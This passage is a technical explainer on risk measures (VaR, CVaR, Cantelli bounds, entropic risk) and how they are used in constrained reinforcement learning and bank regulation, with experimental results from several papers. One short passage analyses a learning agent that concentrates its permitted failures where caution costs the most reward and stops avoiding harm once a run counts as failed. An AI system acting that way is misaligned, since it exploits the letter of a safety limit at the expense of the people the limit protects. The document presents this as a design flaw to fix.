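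VaR is also hard to minimise. Petrik gives an example with two investments and three equally likely outcomes. Rewritten as costs, the outcomes are 1, 1 or 2 for the first investment and 2, 4 or 0 for the second. An investor can split money between them and wants the lowest VaR at α = 40%, which here is the middle of the three costs. With everything in the second investment, the VaR is 2. It falls to 1.33 when two thirds of the money is in the first, rises to 1.6 at four fifths, and then falls to 1 when all of it is in the first. An algorithm that starts from the second investment and makes small improvements will stop at two thirds and miss the best answer. In sequential problems, Petrik notes that finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

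### Two robots that pass separately and fail together

Two robots fail independently, each with a 4% chance of a failure that costs 100. At α = 5%, each robot has a VaR of zero because 4% is below 5%. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is above 5%, and the chance that both fail is 0.16%. The VaR of their total cost is therefore 100, even though their separate VaRs sum to zero.

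CVaR gives each robot a risk of 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80. For the pair, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 0.16% in which the cost is 200 and another 4.84% in which it is 100, so the CVaR is

$$\frac{0.0016 \times 200 + 0.0484 \times 100}{0.05} = 103.2$$

This is more than 80 but less than 160, as subadditivity requires.

A regulator who certifies each robot separately with a VaR limit of zero would accept both, although the pair fails the same limit. The jump in VaR from zero to 100 correctly reflects that a failure is more likely with two robots than with one. The separate zeros are misleading because they make a 4% chance of failure look like no risk.

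Someone who wants to keep the chance constraint can divide the permitted probability among the robots. If the total cost exceeds ℓ + ℓ′, then either the first robot's cost exceeds ℓ or the second's exceeds ℓ′. It follows that

$$P(Z + Z' > \ell + \ell') \le P(Z > \ell) + P(Z' > \ell')$$

whether or not the robots are independent. To keep the pair within 5%, the regulator can limit each robot to 2.5%. For a fleet of 100, each robot gets 0.05%, and checking such a small probability takes a great many runs.

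### How an optimiser uses the permitted failures

A fixed policy may happen to have large losses beyond the threshold, but an optimiser under a VaR limit may choose such losses because they let it meet the limit with the least sacrifice to its objective. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, analysed this for an investor who trades between a safe bond and risky shares until a fixed date. The investor maximises the expected utility of final wealth and is risk-averse, so each further loss of the same size reduces utility more than the one before. The limit requires final wealth to stay above a floor with probability at least 1 − α.

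The market in the model is complete, which means that the investor can buy a payment for any particular final state of the economy. Payments in a crash cost the most for their probability. The best strategy under the limit divides the final states into three groups:

- In good states, the investor behaves much like someone without a limit, but with a little less wealth.
- In moderately bad states, the investor buys just enough protection to finish exactly at the floor.
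- In the worst states, which have a total probability of exactly α, the investor buys no protection.

The investor's optimal choice is to leave the worst states unprotected, because they are the most expensive to insure and the limit permits failure with a set probability. To pay for protection in the intermediate states, the investor accepts less wealth in all the others, including the worst, and so loses more in a crash than an otherwise identical investor with no limit. For a standard class of utility functions and steady market conditions, Basak and Shapiro prove that the expected loss in these extreme states is at least as large with the limit as without it.

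The size of the effect depends on the case. One that they plot has a logarithmic utility, a floor at 90% of starting wealth, a horizon of one year and α = 1%. Their formulas give these figures:

| | No limit | VaR limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing below the floor | 28% | 1% |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of states, as a share of starting wealth | 60% | 65% |
| Average gap below the floor over all states, as a share of starting wealth | 5.1% | 0.5% |

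The limit makes the worst 1% of states somewhat worse but removes most of the moderate losses. Someone who cared only about the average gap below the floor would welcome it. Basak and Shapiro are more concerned about the worst states because regulators impose such limits to prevent insolvency, which the largest losses are most likely to cause.

The limit also changes behaviour before the final date. If the market falls to a level where the investor could finish on either side of the floor, they hold more in shares than an investor without a limit, hoping to get back above the floor. In the plotted case, with half the year left, the formulas give a holding more than 1.5 times the unrestricted one.

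Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of the shortfall below the floor, valued at market prices, instead of the probability of a shortfall. The investor then also buys some protection in the worst states. Compared with an investor who has no limit, this investor finishes with more wealth in those states and never holds a larger share of wealth in risky assets.

Later work qualifies the result. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* adds jumps in prices and finds that they push the investor towards insuring all the bad states, which reduces the problem. However, an investor who underestimates the jumps breaches the VaR limit. Basak and Shapiro apply the limit only once, to final wealth. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*, cite work by Cuoco and colleagues in which a VaR limit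 that applies throughout the trading period reduces risk-taking.

Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, get a worse result by considering traders who care less and less about each further loss, perhaps because they can lose their job only once. Such a trader can choose a payoff that almost always yields a small gain but has a probability below α of an enormous loss. The VaR limit allows this payoff however large the loss is. If the price of a payment in the worst states has no upper bound, the limit doesn't reduce the utility the trader can achieve at all. The trades behind ρ-arbitrage have the same kind of payoff.

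A learning system under a chance constraint is more like this trader than like Basak and Shapiro's investor. It has an incentive to use its permitted failures where safe behaviour would reduce its reward the most. For example, a delivery robot might drive carefully on ordinary days and recklessly in the few storms that make careful driving slow.

The constraint also stops discouraging harm once the accumulated cost passes ℓ, because the run already counts as a failure and further harm leaves P(Z > ℓ) unchanged. If the robot can track its accumulated cost, the constraint gives it no incentive to avoid further harm for the rest of the run. A designer can fix this by ending the run as soon as the cost exceeds ℓ, if the machine can be stopped safely.

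### Training with a cost of zero or one

The direct way to train a policy under a chance constraint is to replace the cost of each run with an indicator that is 1 if Z > ℓ and 0 otherwise. The mean of this indicator is the probability of failure, so the chance constraint becomes an ordinary limit on a mean cost, which standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithms can handle.

The difficulty is that the learner gets very little information. A run that finishes just below ℓ gives the same indicator as a run with no cost at all, so the learner has no warning that it is close to failure. As the policy improves, the failures that it learns from become rarer. If p is the probability of failure and N is the number of runs, the estimated failure rate has a relative variance (its variance divided by the square of the true value) of

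$$\frac{1-p}{pN}$$

With 1,000 runs and a failure probability of 2%, about 20 runs contain a failure, and the standard error of the estimated probability is 22% of the true value. With a failure probability of 0.1%, about one run contains a failure, and the standard error is as large as the probability itself.

Limiting CVaR instead of VaR, with the same α and ℓ, gives a stricter constraint that accounts for how large the costs are, but the CVaR estimate still depends mainly on the worst fraction α of runs.

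### The Cantelli bound

Tangri and Calliess use the mean and variance of the cost instead, because every run with a cost contributes to both. Their method relies on Cantelli's inequality. For any cost with mean μ and variance σ², and any λ > 0,

$$P(Z \ge \mu + \lambda) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda^2}$$

Suppose μ is below ℓ, and set λ = ℓ − μ. The right-hand side is then an upper bound on the probability of failure. Requiring this bound to be at most α and rearranging gives

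$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} \le \ell$$

Any policy that satisfies this inequality also satisfies the chance constraint, whatever the shape of its cost distribution. At α = 2%, the square root is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold. If costs had a normal distribution, about two would be enough. The required margin is larger because the inequality has to cover every distribution with the same mean and variance, and no bound that uses only those two quantities can be tighter.

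The Cantelli limit depends on the size of rare losses, even though the chance constraint it enforces does not. At α = 5%, the left-hand side is 20 for policy A and about 44 for policy B, although both have a VaR of zero. If B's rare loss were a million, the left-hand side would be about 444,000.

However, like the mean plus variance, the left-hand side violates monotonicity. Suppose one policy always costs 10, and another costs 10 in 99% of runs and nothing in the rest. At α = 2%, the left-hand side is 10 for the first policy and about 16.9 for the second. A threshold of 15 therefore accepts the first policy and rejects the second, although the second never costs more than 10.

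To train with this limit, the learner has to know how each action affects the variance of the total cost. If the run has accumulated a cost y so far and the next step costs c, the square of the total rises by

$$(y + c)^2 - y^2 = c^2 + 2yc$$

Tangri and Calliess penalize each step by this amount, adjusted for discounting, and give the policy y as an input. A step with the same cost then adds more to the squared total when the run has already been costly, whereas further harm doesn't increase the indicator once the run has failed.

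### The Canary experiments

Tangri and Calliess's method, Canary, builds on constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts how much the policy can change in one update. If no policy reachable in one update satisfies the limits, Canary reduces first the mean and then the Cantelli expression as far as it can before it resumes maximising reward.

Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how far a single update can exceed the limits. The bound leaves out estimation errors and grows to infinity as the discount on future costs approaches zero. The experiments use undiscounted costs, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them, and the evidence for Canary's safety there comes from the measured results.

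They tested it on three simulated tasks, each with a permitted failure probability of 2%:

- In EcoAnt, a walking robot has to move forward as fast as possible without using more than 150 units of energy.
- In PointGoal, a robot has to reach a target while avoiding hazardous areas, with a cost threshold of 100.
- In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid and pays 1 for each visit to an icy tile, with a threshold of 5.5.

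The comparison includes four other methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has no safety limit, and CPPO adds a CVaR penalty to PPO. CPO uses the indicator cost, and CVaR-CPO applies a CVaR limit within CPO. Tangri and Calliess trained each method 30 times per task with different random seeds. The table gives average failure rates and rewards over the second half of training.

| Method | EcoAnt failures | EcoAnt reward | PointGoal failures | PointGoal reward | IcyLake failures | IcyLake reward |
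|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 |
| PPO | 69.4% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 69.0 | 30.8% | 1.00 |
| CPO | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8% | 48 | 4.5% | 7.3 | 35.4% | 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 |

Canary has the lowest failure rate on every task, and its failure rate also fluctuates the least. On PointGoal, for example, the standard deviation over the second half of training was 0.6 percentage points for Canary and 3.1 for CPO.

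All 30 of Canary's EcoAnt policies stayed within the limit, but only 87% did on each of the other two tasks, PointGoal and IcyLake, so the claim that it reliably satisfies the constraint everywhere is too strong. For CVaR-CPO, the share was also 87% on PointGoal, but only 53% on IcyLake and 0% on EcoAnt.

Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the weak results of CPPO, the only method whose settings Tangri and Calliess tuned. On IcyLake, CPPO failed in 32% to 37% of runs with each of the 12 combinations of settings they tried. On EcoAnt, no setting brought its failure rate down to 2%.

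Canary's safety came with a large loss of reward on EcoAnt and IcyLake. On EcoAnt, its reward was 81, against 203 for CPO, whose failure rate of 3% was only slightly above the limit. Canary's failure rate was a tenth of the limit, so it probably lost some of that reward by being safer than required. On IcyLake, its reward was 0.67, against 0.93 for CVaR-CPO, whose average failure rate was right at the limit. On PointGoal, the gap between these two methods was small compared with the variation across seeds. In a separate test on IcyLake with several values of α, Canary's failure rate settled between a quarter and half of the permitted level.

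On EcoAnt and PointGoal, none of Canary's policies satisfied the Cantelli limit by the end of training, though most satisfied the chance constraint. The limit requires the mean to be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold, but in the median case it was 6.1 below on EcoAnt and 5.0 below on PointGoal. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the failure rates are at most 2.6% and 3.8%, respectively.

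Assuming a normal distribution would be dangerous. At the same distances, it would predict failure probabilities of around one in a billion on EcoAnt and one in ten million on PointGoal. The actual rate was about two million times higher on EcoAnt and thirty thousand times higher on PointGoal.

Tangri and Calliess also explain why Canary's estimates are steadier. Under some technical assumptions, the relative variance of the estimated constraint and of its gradient, which tells the learner how to change the policy, is proportional to the following:

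| Constraint | Relative variance | Runs that contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 1/(pN) | those that exceed ℓ |
| CVaR | 1/(αN) | the worst share α |
| Cantelli | 1/(fN) | those with any cost |

Here f is the probability that a run has any cost. On EcoAnt, where every movement uses energy, f is close to 1 and almost every run is informative. Tightening α then makes the indicator and CVaR estimates noisier but leaves the Cantelli estimate about as precise. Measurements on IcyLake followed this pattern.

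Canary's main statistical advantage disappears when nonzero costs are rare. If a run has a nonzero cost only when the robot crashes, f equals p, and the Cantelli estimate has no more data to work with than the indicator. Chance constraints are best suited to such all-or-nothing failures.

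## Limiting the average of the worst outcomes with CVaR

When failures vary in severity, a designer can limit the average cost of the worst runs instead of the probability of crossing a threshold. The constraint is CVaR_α(Z) ≤ d, where Z is the cost of a run. At α = 5%, the worst 5% of runs must have an average cost of at most d, so a crash with a cost of a million raises that average far more than one with a cost of 100.

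### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Computing CVaR from its definition means finding the worst outcomes first, and these change whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, avoid this by calculating VaR and CVaR together in one minimisation:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{E[(Z-\eta)_+]}{\alpha}\right\}$$

Here (x)₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise, so (Z − η)₊ is the amount by which the cost exceeds η. η is like a reserve that an operator sets aside before each run. The operator then pays a penalty of 1/α for each unit of cost above the reserve, or 20 per unit when α = 5%. CVaR is the lowest expected total of reserve plus penalty that the operator can achieve by choosing η.

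To see why, suppose the operator raises the reserve by one small unit. This costs one unit in every run and saves 1/α units in each run whose cost exceeds η, so the expected total changes at the rate

$$1 - \frac{P(Z > \eta)}{\alpha}$$

The rate is negative as long as P(Z > η) is above α and is never negative after that, so VaR_α is a best reserve. With that reserve, only the worst share α of outcomes can produce an overrun, and the expected overrun is

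$$E[(Z-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)_+] = \int_0^{\alpha}\left(\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z) - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)\right)du$$

Dividing by α and adding the reserve back gives the average of VaR_u over all levels u from 0 to α, which is the definition of CVaR.

Policy B costs 100 in 1% of runs and nothing otherwise, so its VaR at α = 5% is zero. The expected total is 0.01 × 100 / 0.05 = 20 with no reserve and 50 + 0.01 × 50 / 0.05 = 60 with a reserve of 50. The best reserve is zero, so the CVaR is 20.

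The formula also shows that CVaR is convex in the cost. If the operator faces the average of two costs Z and Z′ and holds the average of their best reserves, the overrun in each outcome is at most the average of the overruns for Z and Z′. The expected total is then at most the average of the two CVaRs. The CVaR of the averaged cost is no higher than this total, because it uses the best reserve for that cost.

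This is useful in optimisation. Suppose a designer has N equally likely scenarios and a decision x that costs z_i(x) in scenario i. The decision satisfies the CVaR limit if and only if there are a reserve η and non-negative numbers u_i such that

$$u_i \ge z_i(x) - \eta \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i \le d$$

If the costs are linear in x, so are all these conditions, and ordinary linear-programming software can solve the problem with thousands of scenarios. Unlike with VaR, the search cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002) used this approach in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* to maximise expected return under CVaR limits, with a portfolio of S&P 100 shares as their case study.

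Learned policies get less of this benefit, because the cost of a run is not a convex function of a neural network's parameters. Convexity also applies to averaging costs, but not to choosing between policies at random. Suppose one policy always costs 10 and another costs 100 in 1% of runs and zero otherwise. At α = 10%, each has a CVaR of 10, so each meets a limit of 10. A robot that flips a coin before each run to choose between them has a CVaR of 14.5 and violates the limit, because its worst 10% of runs consists of the 0.5% that cost 100 and another 9.5% that cost 10.

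### Costs that jump

Reinforcement learning papers often define CVaR as the mean cost of runs at or above VaR. This is correct when the cost has a continuous distribution, but it can be badly wrong when a single value, such as zero, has a large probability.

Policy B's VaR at α = 5% is zero, and every run costs at least zero, so the mean cost of runs at or above VaR is the overall mean of 1. Counting only runs strictly above VaR gives 100. The correct CVaR is 20, because the worst 5% of runs consists of the 1% that cost 100 and another 4% that cost nothing.

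The talk abstract *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes CVaR as a weighted average of VaR and the mean of the outcomes strictly above it, with weights that come from how CVaR "splits the atom" of probability at VaR. For policy B, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

Neither shortcut is coherent. In the earlier example, two independent robots each have a 4% chance of a failure that costs 100. At α = 5%, the mean at or above VaR is 4 for each robot but 102 for the pair, which breaks subadditivity. The mean strictly above VaR breaks monotonicity. If 2% of policy B's runs go from a cost of 0 to a cost of 10, its mean strictly above VaR falls from 100 to 40 even though no run's cost has fallen, while its CVaR rises from 20 to 24.

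Assuming that real costs are continuous does not avoid the issue. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* points out that models based on scenarios and finite samples are common and always have jumps. The remedy is to count part of the borderline outcome. With 30 runs and α = 5%, the worst 5% is 1.5 runs, so the estimate adds the highest cost to half the second highest and divides by 1.5.

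### A cautious substitute for the chance constraint

A limit on CVaR implies the chance constraint with the same α and ℓ. CVaR is an average of VaR_u over levels u up to α, and none of these is below VaR_α. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \le \ell \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) \le \ell \;\Rightarrow\; P(Z > \ell) \le \alpha$$

This lets a designer who really wants a chance constraint optimise something easier. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, construct a general class of convex conditions strict enough that any decision that meets them also meets the chance constraint. The idea is to replace the indicator of failure, which jumps from 0 to 1 at ℓ, with a convex function ψ that is never below it. If ψ is non-negative and non-decreasing with ψ(0) = 1, then for any t > 0

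$$P(Z > \ell) \le E\left[\psi\left(\frac{Z-\ell}{t}\right)\right]$$

and it is enough to keep the right-hand side at or below α.

The best choice is ψ(x) = (1 + x)₊. Any other convex ψ lies on or above some straight line that passes through 1 at x = 0, and it never goes below zero. Changing t turns that line into 1 + x, unless the line is flat, in which case the bound is useless. Substituting (1 + x)₊ and writing η = ℓ − t turns the condition into

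$$\eta + \frac{E[(Z-\eta)_+]}{\alpha} \le \ell$$

which is the CVaR limit. CVaR is the tightest convex approximation in this sense: among all conditions of this type, it rejects the fewest acceptable decisions. It is also never stricter than the Cantelli limit, which uses the function (1 + x)². For policy B at α = 5%, the Cantelli expression is about 44 and the CVaR is 20.

"Tightest" applies only to approximations built in this way, and researchers have looked for better ones since, as in *ALSO-X and ALSO-X+*.

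The shape of the tail determines how much stricter a CVaR limit is than a chance constraint at the same α. If every failure has a cost of ten times the threshold ℓ and every other run has zero cost, a CVaR limit at α = 5% permits failures in at most 0.5% of runs. If costs are exponentially distributed, the same limit is equivalent to a chance constraint that lets the cost exceed ℓ in about 1.8% of runs.

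Stanford's lecture slides *Chance Constrained Optimization* give a small numerical example with five decision variables and ten constraints that must all hold with probability 90%. The CVaR limit, labeled "Markov approximation" in the slides, produced a solution that met all ten constraints in 96% of 10,000 test samples, so it failed less than half as often as allowed. Its objective value was 3.60, where higher is better. Planning for average conditions gave 7.98 but met all the constraints in only 3% of samples.

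A designer who cares only about the probability of failure can recover some of the lost performance by changing the tail level. Mausser and Romanko (2014), in *CVaR proxies for minimizing scenario-based Value-at-Risk*, note that someone who minimises CVaR to reduce VaR has no reason to use the same level for both. The designer could limit CVaR at the 10% level and then check on fresh runs whether the failure rate is below 5%. The CVaR limit no longer guarantees that rate, so the designer has to rely on the check. If large failures are worse than small ones, there is less reason to loosen the limit, because it should rule out policies with rare but enormous costs.

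### Heavy tails and the banking rules

Bank regulators have made the same move from VaR to CVaR. In 2016, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced 99% VaR (α = 1%) with 97.5% expected shortfall (CVaR at α = 2.5%) in its rules for the capital that banks hold against market losses. It did so mainly because VaR does not capture the size of losses beyond its threshold.

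The new level leaves the requirement almost unchanged when losses have a normal distribution. VaR at 1% is then 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and CVaR at 2.5% is 2.34. The two measures separate when the tail is heavier. A standard example is the Pareto tail, in which the probability of exceeding z falls as a power of z:

$$P(Z > z) = \left(\frac{m}{z}\right)^{a} \quad \text{for } z \ge m$$

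A smaller index a means a heavier tail. Solving for the quantile gives VaR_u = m u^(−1/a), and averaging this over u from 0 to α gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{a}{a-1}\,\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) \quad \text{for } a > 1$$

| Distribution | CVaR at 2.5% ÷ VaR at 2.5% | CVaR at 2.5% ÷ VaR at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean zero | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Pareto, a = 5 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
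| Pareto, a = 2 | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 3.00 | 1.63 |
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | 11.00 | 4.78 |

For a normal distribution, the ratio of CVaR to VaR approaches 1 as α shrinks, so VaR at a small enough α approximates the average cost in the tail beyond it. For a Pareto tail, the ratio is the same at every α. If the tail index a is 1.5, the average cost in the tail beyond VaR is three times VaR.

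When a is 1 or less, the mean cost and the CVaR at every level are infinite, although VaR is still finite. No policy with such a tail can satisfy a CVaR limit. Rejecting these policies is arguably right, but no finite set of runs can show that their CVaR is infinite, because the average of any sample is finite.

### Rare catastrophes and the choice of α

Policy A has a cost of 20 in 5% of runs, and its CVaR at α = 5% is 20, the same as B's. CVaR averages all costs in the tail, so at this level it is the same whether every cost in the tail is 20 or the tail is a mix of 0s and 100s that averages 20. Suppose a third policy, C, has a cost of 10,000 in one run out of 10,000 and zero otherwise. All three policies have a mean cost of 1.

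| Tail level | A (20 in 5% of runs) | B (100 in 1%) | C (10,000 in 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1% | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 100 | 10,000 |

At 5%, the one run in 10,000 that costs 10,000 makes up 1/500 of the tail, and free runs make up the rest. If a policy causes harm with a probability of at most α, and every other run is free, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{E[Z]}{\alpha}$$

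When at least 95% of runs cause no harm, a CVaR limit of 25 at the 5% level is the same as a limit of 1.25 on the mean, so it has the mean's main weakness. Such a low rate of harm is likely in safety work, where a well-trained system may go thousands of runs without causing any.

E[Z]/α is also the highest CVaR that a non-negative cost with that mean can have. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses this bound to compare limits on the mean with limits on CVaR. Keeping the mean at or below 25 guarantees only that the average of the worst 5% is at most 500. Policies A, B and C each have a mean of 1 and the highest possible CVaR for that mean, 1/0.05 = 20.

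The designer can avoid dilution by choosing an α no larger than the probability of the catastrophe that matters most. Separating B from C requires an α below 1%. But a smaller α leaves fewer runs for estimating the tail, so the designer may not be able to check the limit.

Krokhmal and colleagues suggest shaping the distribution by limiting CVaR at several levels. For example, A and B would meet limits of 25 at the 5% level and 150 at the 0.1% level, but C would not. Spectral measures instead combine the CVaR values at several levels into one number.

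### CVaR limits in reinforcement learning

Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC; Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first deep-learning methods to limit the CVaR of cost. The paper motivates the method with a two-step problem in which an agent earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 each time it moves, with a cost budget of 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has a mean cost of 1.8, which is within the budget, but its cost is 2 with probability 81%. The example shows that a policy can meet a budget on average and still exceed it often, though here only by 0.05.

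WCSAC builds on soft actor-critic, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and others (the critics) predict their consequences. Sampling long runs to estimate CVaR is expensive, so Yang and colleagues had a critic predict the mean μ and variance σ² of the future cost and assumed a normal distribution. CVaR then has a simple formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu + \frac{\varphi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\right)}{\alpha}\,\sigma$$

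where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At α = 5%, this is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations.

The assumption is convenient but unsafe when failures are rare. At α = 5%, policies A and B both have a CVaR of 20, but the formula gives 10 for A and 21.5 for B. At α = 1%, B has a CVaR of 100, but the formula gives 27.5, so B would pass a limit of 30. The formula also violates monotonicity, because it is a mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

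More recent methods don't assume that costs are normally distributed and instead have the critic predict quantiles of the cost. Keswani and colleagues estimate CVaR by averaging sampled quantiles from the upper tail. They prove that if the predicted quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, the error in CVaR is at most δ/√α, or about 4.5δ at the 5% level. They adjust the weight of the safety penalty using the costs of recent runs instead of the critic's prediction, so that errors in the critic don't affect the weight. Their method had the lowest cost on seven of ten benchmark tasks, though the main comparison is between average costs per episode, which doesn't directly measure the tail.

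The *BCPPO* experiments provide better evidence that a policy can keep its mean cost within a limit while its tail cost exceeds that limit. They compare seven methods on five simulated tasks, three involving navigation and two involving walking or hopping robots. Each method was trained with five random seeds on each task, giving 175 final policies, and each policy ran for 20 test episodes. The cost was a small amount for each action plus an occasional spike of 5 or 10.

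Of the 175 final policies, 18 met the mean-cost budget but exceeded it in CVaR at α = 5%. The share is higher among policies that met the mean limit, because many of the 175 did not. The clearest case is the Push1 task, which had a budget of 0.65 per step. PPO-Lagrangian, which limits only the mean, had an average cost of 0.44 and an average CVaR of 1.33, about twice the budget. Its return was the second highest of the seven methods on that task. Tetteh and Fleming's navigation experiments had produced no case where the mean cost met the budget but the CVaR exceeded it.

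The exact count is only a rough guide. The spikes occur whenever the robot's sensor readings exceed an arbitrary size, so they don't represent a physical danger. With 20 episodes, the worst 5% is a single episode, so each CVaR is just the highest cost observed. The budget was also stricter on some tasks than on others. For the walking robot it was 3.4 per step, while six of the seven methods had an average CVaR below 0.8, so that task could hardly reveal a gap.

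The same experiments show that caution can reduce returns. On the hopping task, a method that gives extra weight to the worst runs had an average CVaR of 0.009, compared with 0.015 for constrained policy optimisation, which limits only the mean. Both were within the budget of 0.016, but the more cautious method had a return of 607, compared with 2,341 for constrained policy optimisation.

BCPPO trains five cost critics and penalises actions on which their predictions disagree, rather than limiting CVaR. Disagreement may mean that the training data does not cover the situation. The penalty is part of the mean-cost controller, so it has no effect when that controller is inactive, as it was in 99.9% of the recorded updates on the walking task.

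### When learning from the worst runs stalls

The standard way to train a policy on CVaR is to run it N times, keep the αN worst runs, and make the actions in those runs less likely, weighting each run by how far its cost exceeds the estimated VaR. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) explains why this is often slow and sometimes fails.

With 20 runs and α = 10%, the learner uses two runs and discards 18. The discarded runs include all the successful ones, so if the robot finds a safe route, the update ignores it. Luo and Delage call this "blindness to success", a term from earlier work by Greenberg and colleagues. The policy also doesn't change if the worst runs all have the same cost, because none of them then exceeds the estimated VaR and the update is zero. This can easily happen early in training, when a robot wanders until time runs out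 and ends each run with the same high cost.

Their remedy adds a second term to the objective, the average of VaR_β over tail levels β between 0 and α. By definition, this average is CVaR, so the goal stays the same, but the learner can improve VaR step by step using data from every run. The procedure is as follows:

1. A network learns to predict the quantiles of the remaining cost in each state, using all the runs.
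2. For each run, the algorithm draws a tail level β at random between 0 and α and takes the predicted quantile as the run's allowance.
3. After each step, it subtracts the cost incurred and finds the tail level in the new state that matches the remaining allowance.
4. It makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the quantile at the current level predicted, and less likely if it was worse.

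The algorithm then combines this update with the standard one.

Luo and Delage tested the new method on three small tasks with ten random seeds each, adding noise to part of each environment so that avoiding that part was clearly the cautious choice. In a maze, the shortest route crossed a square whose reward had a standard deviation of 30, and a longer route avoided it. The standard method failed to learn a reasonable policy because its worst runs tied, while the new method quickly settled on the longer route. In a simulated moon landing with noisy rewards on the right half of the ground, the new method was the only one that came close to always landing on the left.

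On the third task, balancing a pendulum, the standard method learned slowly but avoided the noisy region, while two newer methods earned high returns without consistently avoiding it. Whether the standard method stalls therefore depends on the task. Luo and Delage have not proved that their updates converge, and their experiments optimise the CVaR of the reward rather than enforce a separate safety limit. But the same gradient appears in a CVaR constraint, so a learner with a safety limit can run into the same difficulties.

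A CVaR limit can also stop a learner from exploring. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) trained a WCSAC agent in a maze with two paths. On the short path, a guard occasionally imposes a very high cost. The long path has a fixed cost within the limit. When the guard imposed its cost rarely enough, the agent took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the long path's cost, an error it never corrected because it rarely went there.

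The agent explored with a deliberately low estimate of CVaR where several cost critics disagreed, and it found the long path. The low estimates can also lead the agent into places that turn out to be dangerous, so the method is easier to justify in a simulator than on a physical robot.

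## Weighting losses exponentially with the entropic measure

Policy A incurs a cost of 20 in 5% of runs, and policy B incurs a cost of 100 in 1% of runs. Both have a CVaR of 20 at α = 5%. The entropic risk measure gives them different values because the weight of each outcome grows exponentially with its cost, at a rate set by the risk-aversion parameter θ.

### Deriving the measure from exponential utility

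In expected-utility theory, a decision maker converts every possible cost into a level of dissatisfaction and compares policies by their average dissatisfaction. Exponential utility sets the dissatisfaction with a cost z at exp(θz), so dissatisfaction grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, each time the cost rises by 1/θ. If θ = 0.05, this is an increase of 20 units.

An average of exponentials is not in units of cost, so a designer can't compare it with a budget. The remedy is to find the certainty equivalent, the sure cost c that the decision maker dislikes exactly as much as the random cost Z:

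$$\exp(\theta c) = E[\exp(\theta Z)] \;\Rightarrow\; c = \frac{1}{\theta}\ln E[\exp(\theta Z)] = \rho_\theta(Z)$$

Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, describe a certainty equivalent as the most that a rational, risk-averse person would pay for insurance against the uncertain cost. For the two policies at θ = 0.05, it is

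$$\rho(A) = 20\ln(0.95 + 0.05e) \approx 1.65, \qquad \rho(B) = 20\ln(0.99 + 0.01e^{5}) \approx 18.1$$

Both policies have a mean loss of 1, but only A meets a budget of 10. An operator who chooses θ = 0.05 is in effect willing to accept a certain loss 18 times the expected loss to avoid B. A smaller θ would suit an operator who finds that tradeoff absurd.

According to *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), Howard and Matheson first studied this criterion for sequential decisions in 1972. A year later, Jacobson applied it to linear systems with quadratic costs, and Whittle and colleagues extended it to systems that the controller can only partly observe. Smith and Chapman recount this later history and list uses in missile guidance, inventory control, vehicle suspensions and satellites. They use a negative θ and an exponent of −θ/2, so a value of 0.05 here corresponds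 to θ = −0.1 in their paper.

### Between the mean and the worst case

When θ is small, expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives

$$\rho_\theta(Z) \approx E[Z] + \frac{\theta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(Z)$$

The right-hand side approaches the mean as θ goes to zero, and the formula is exact at every θ if the cost has a normal distribution.

For large θ, suppose that the largest possible cost is M and has probability p. That outcome alone contributes p·exp(θM) to the expected value, so

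$$M - \frac{\ln(1/p)}{\theta} \;\le\; \rho_\theta(Z) \;\le\; M$$

and the risk approaches the worst case as θ grows.

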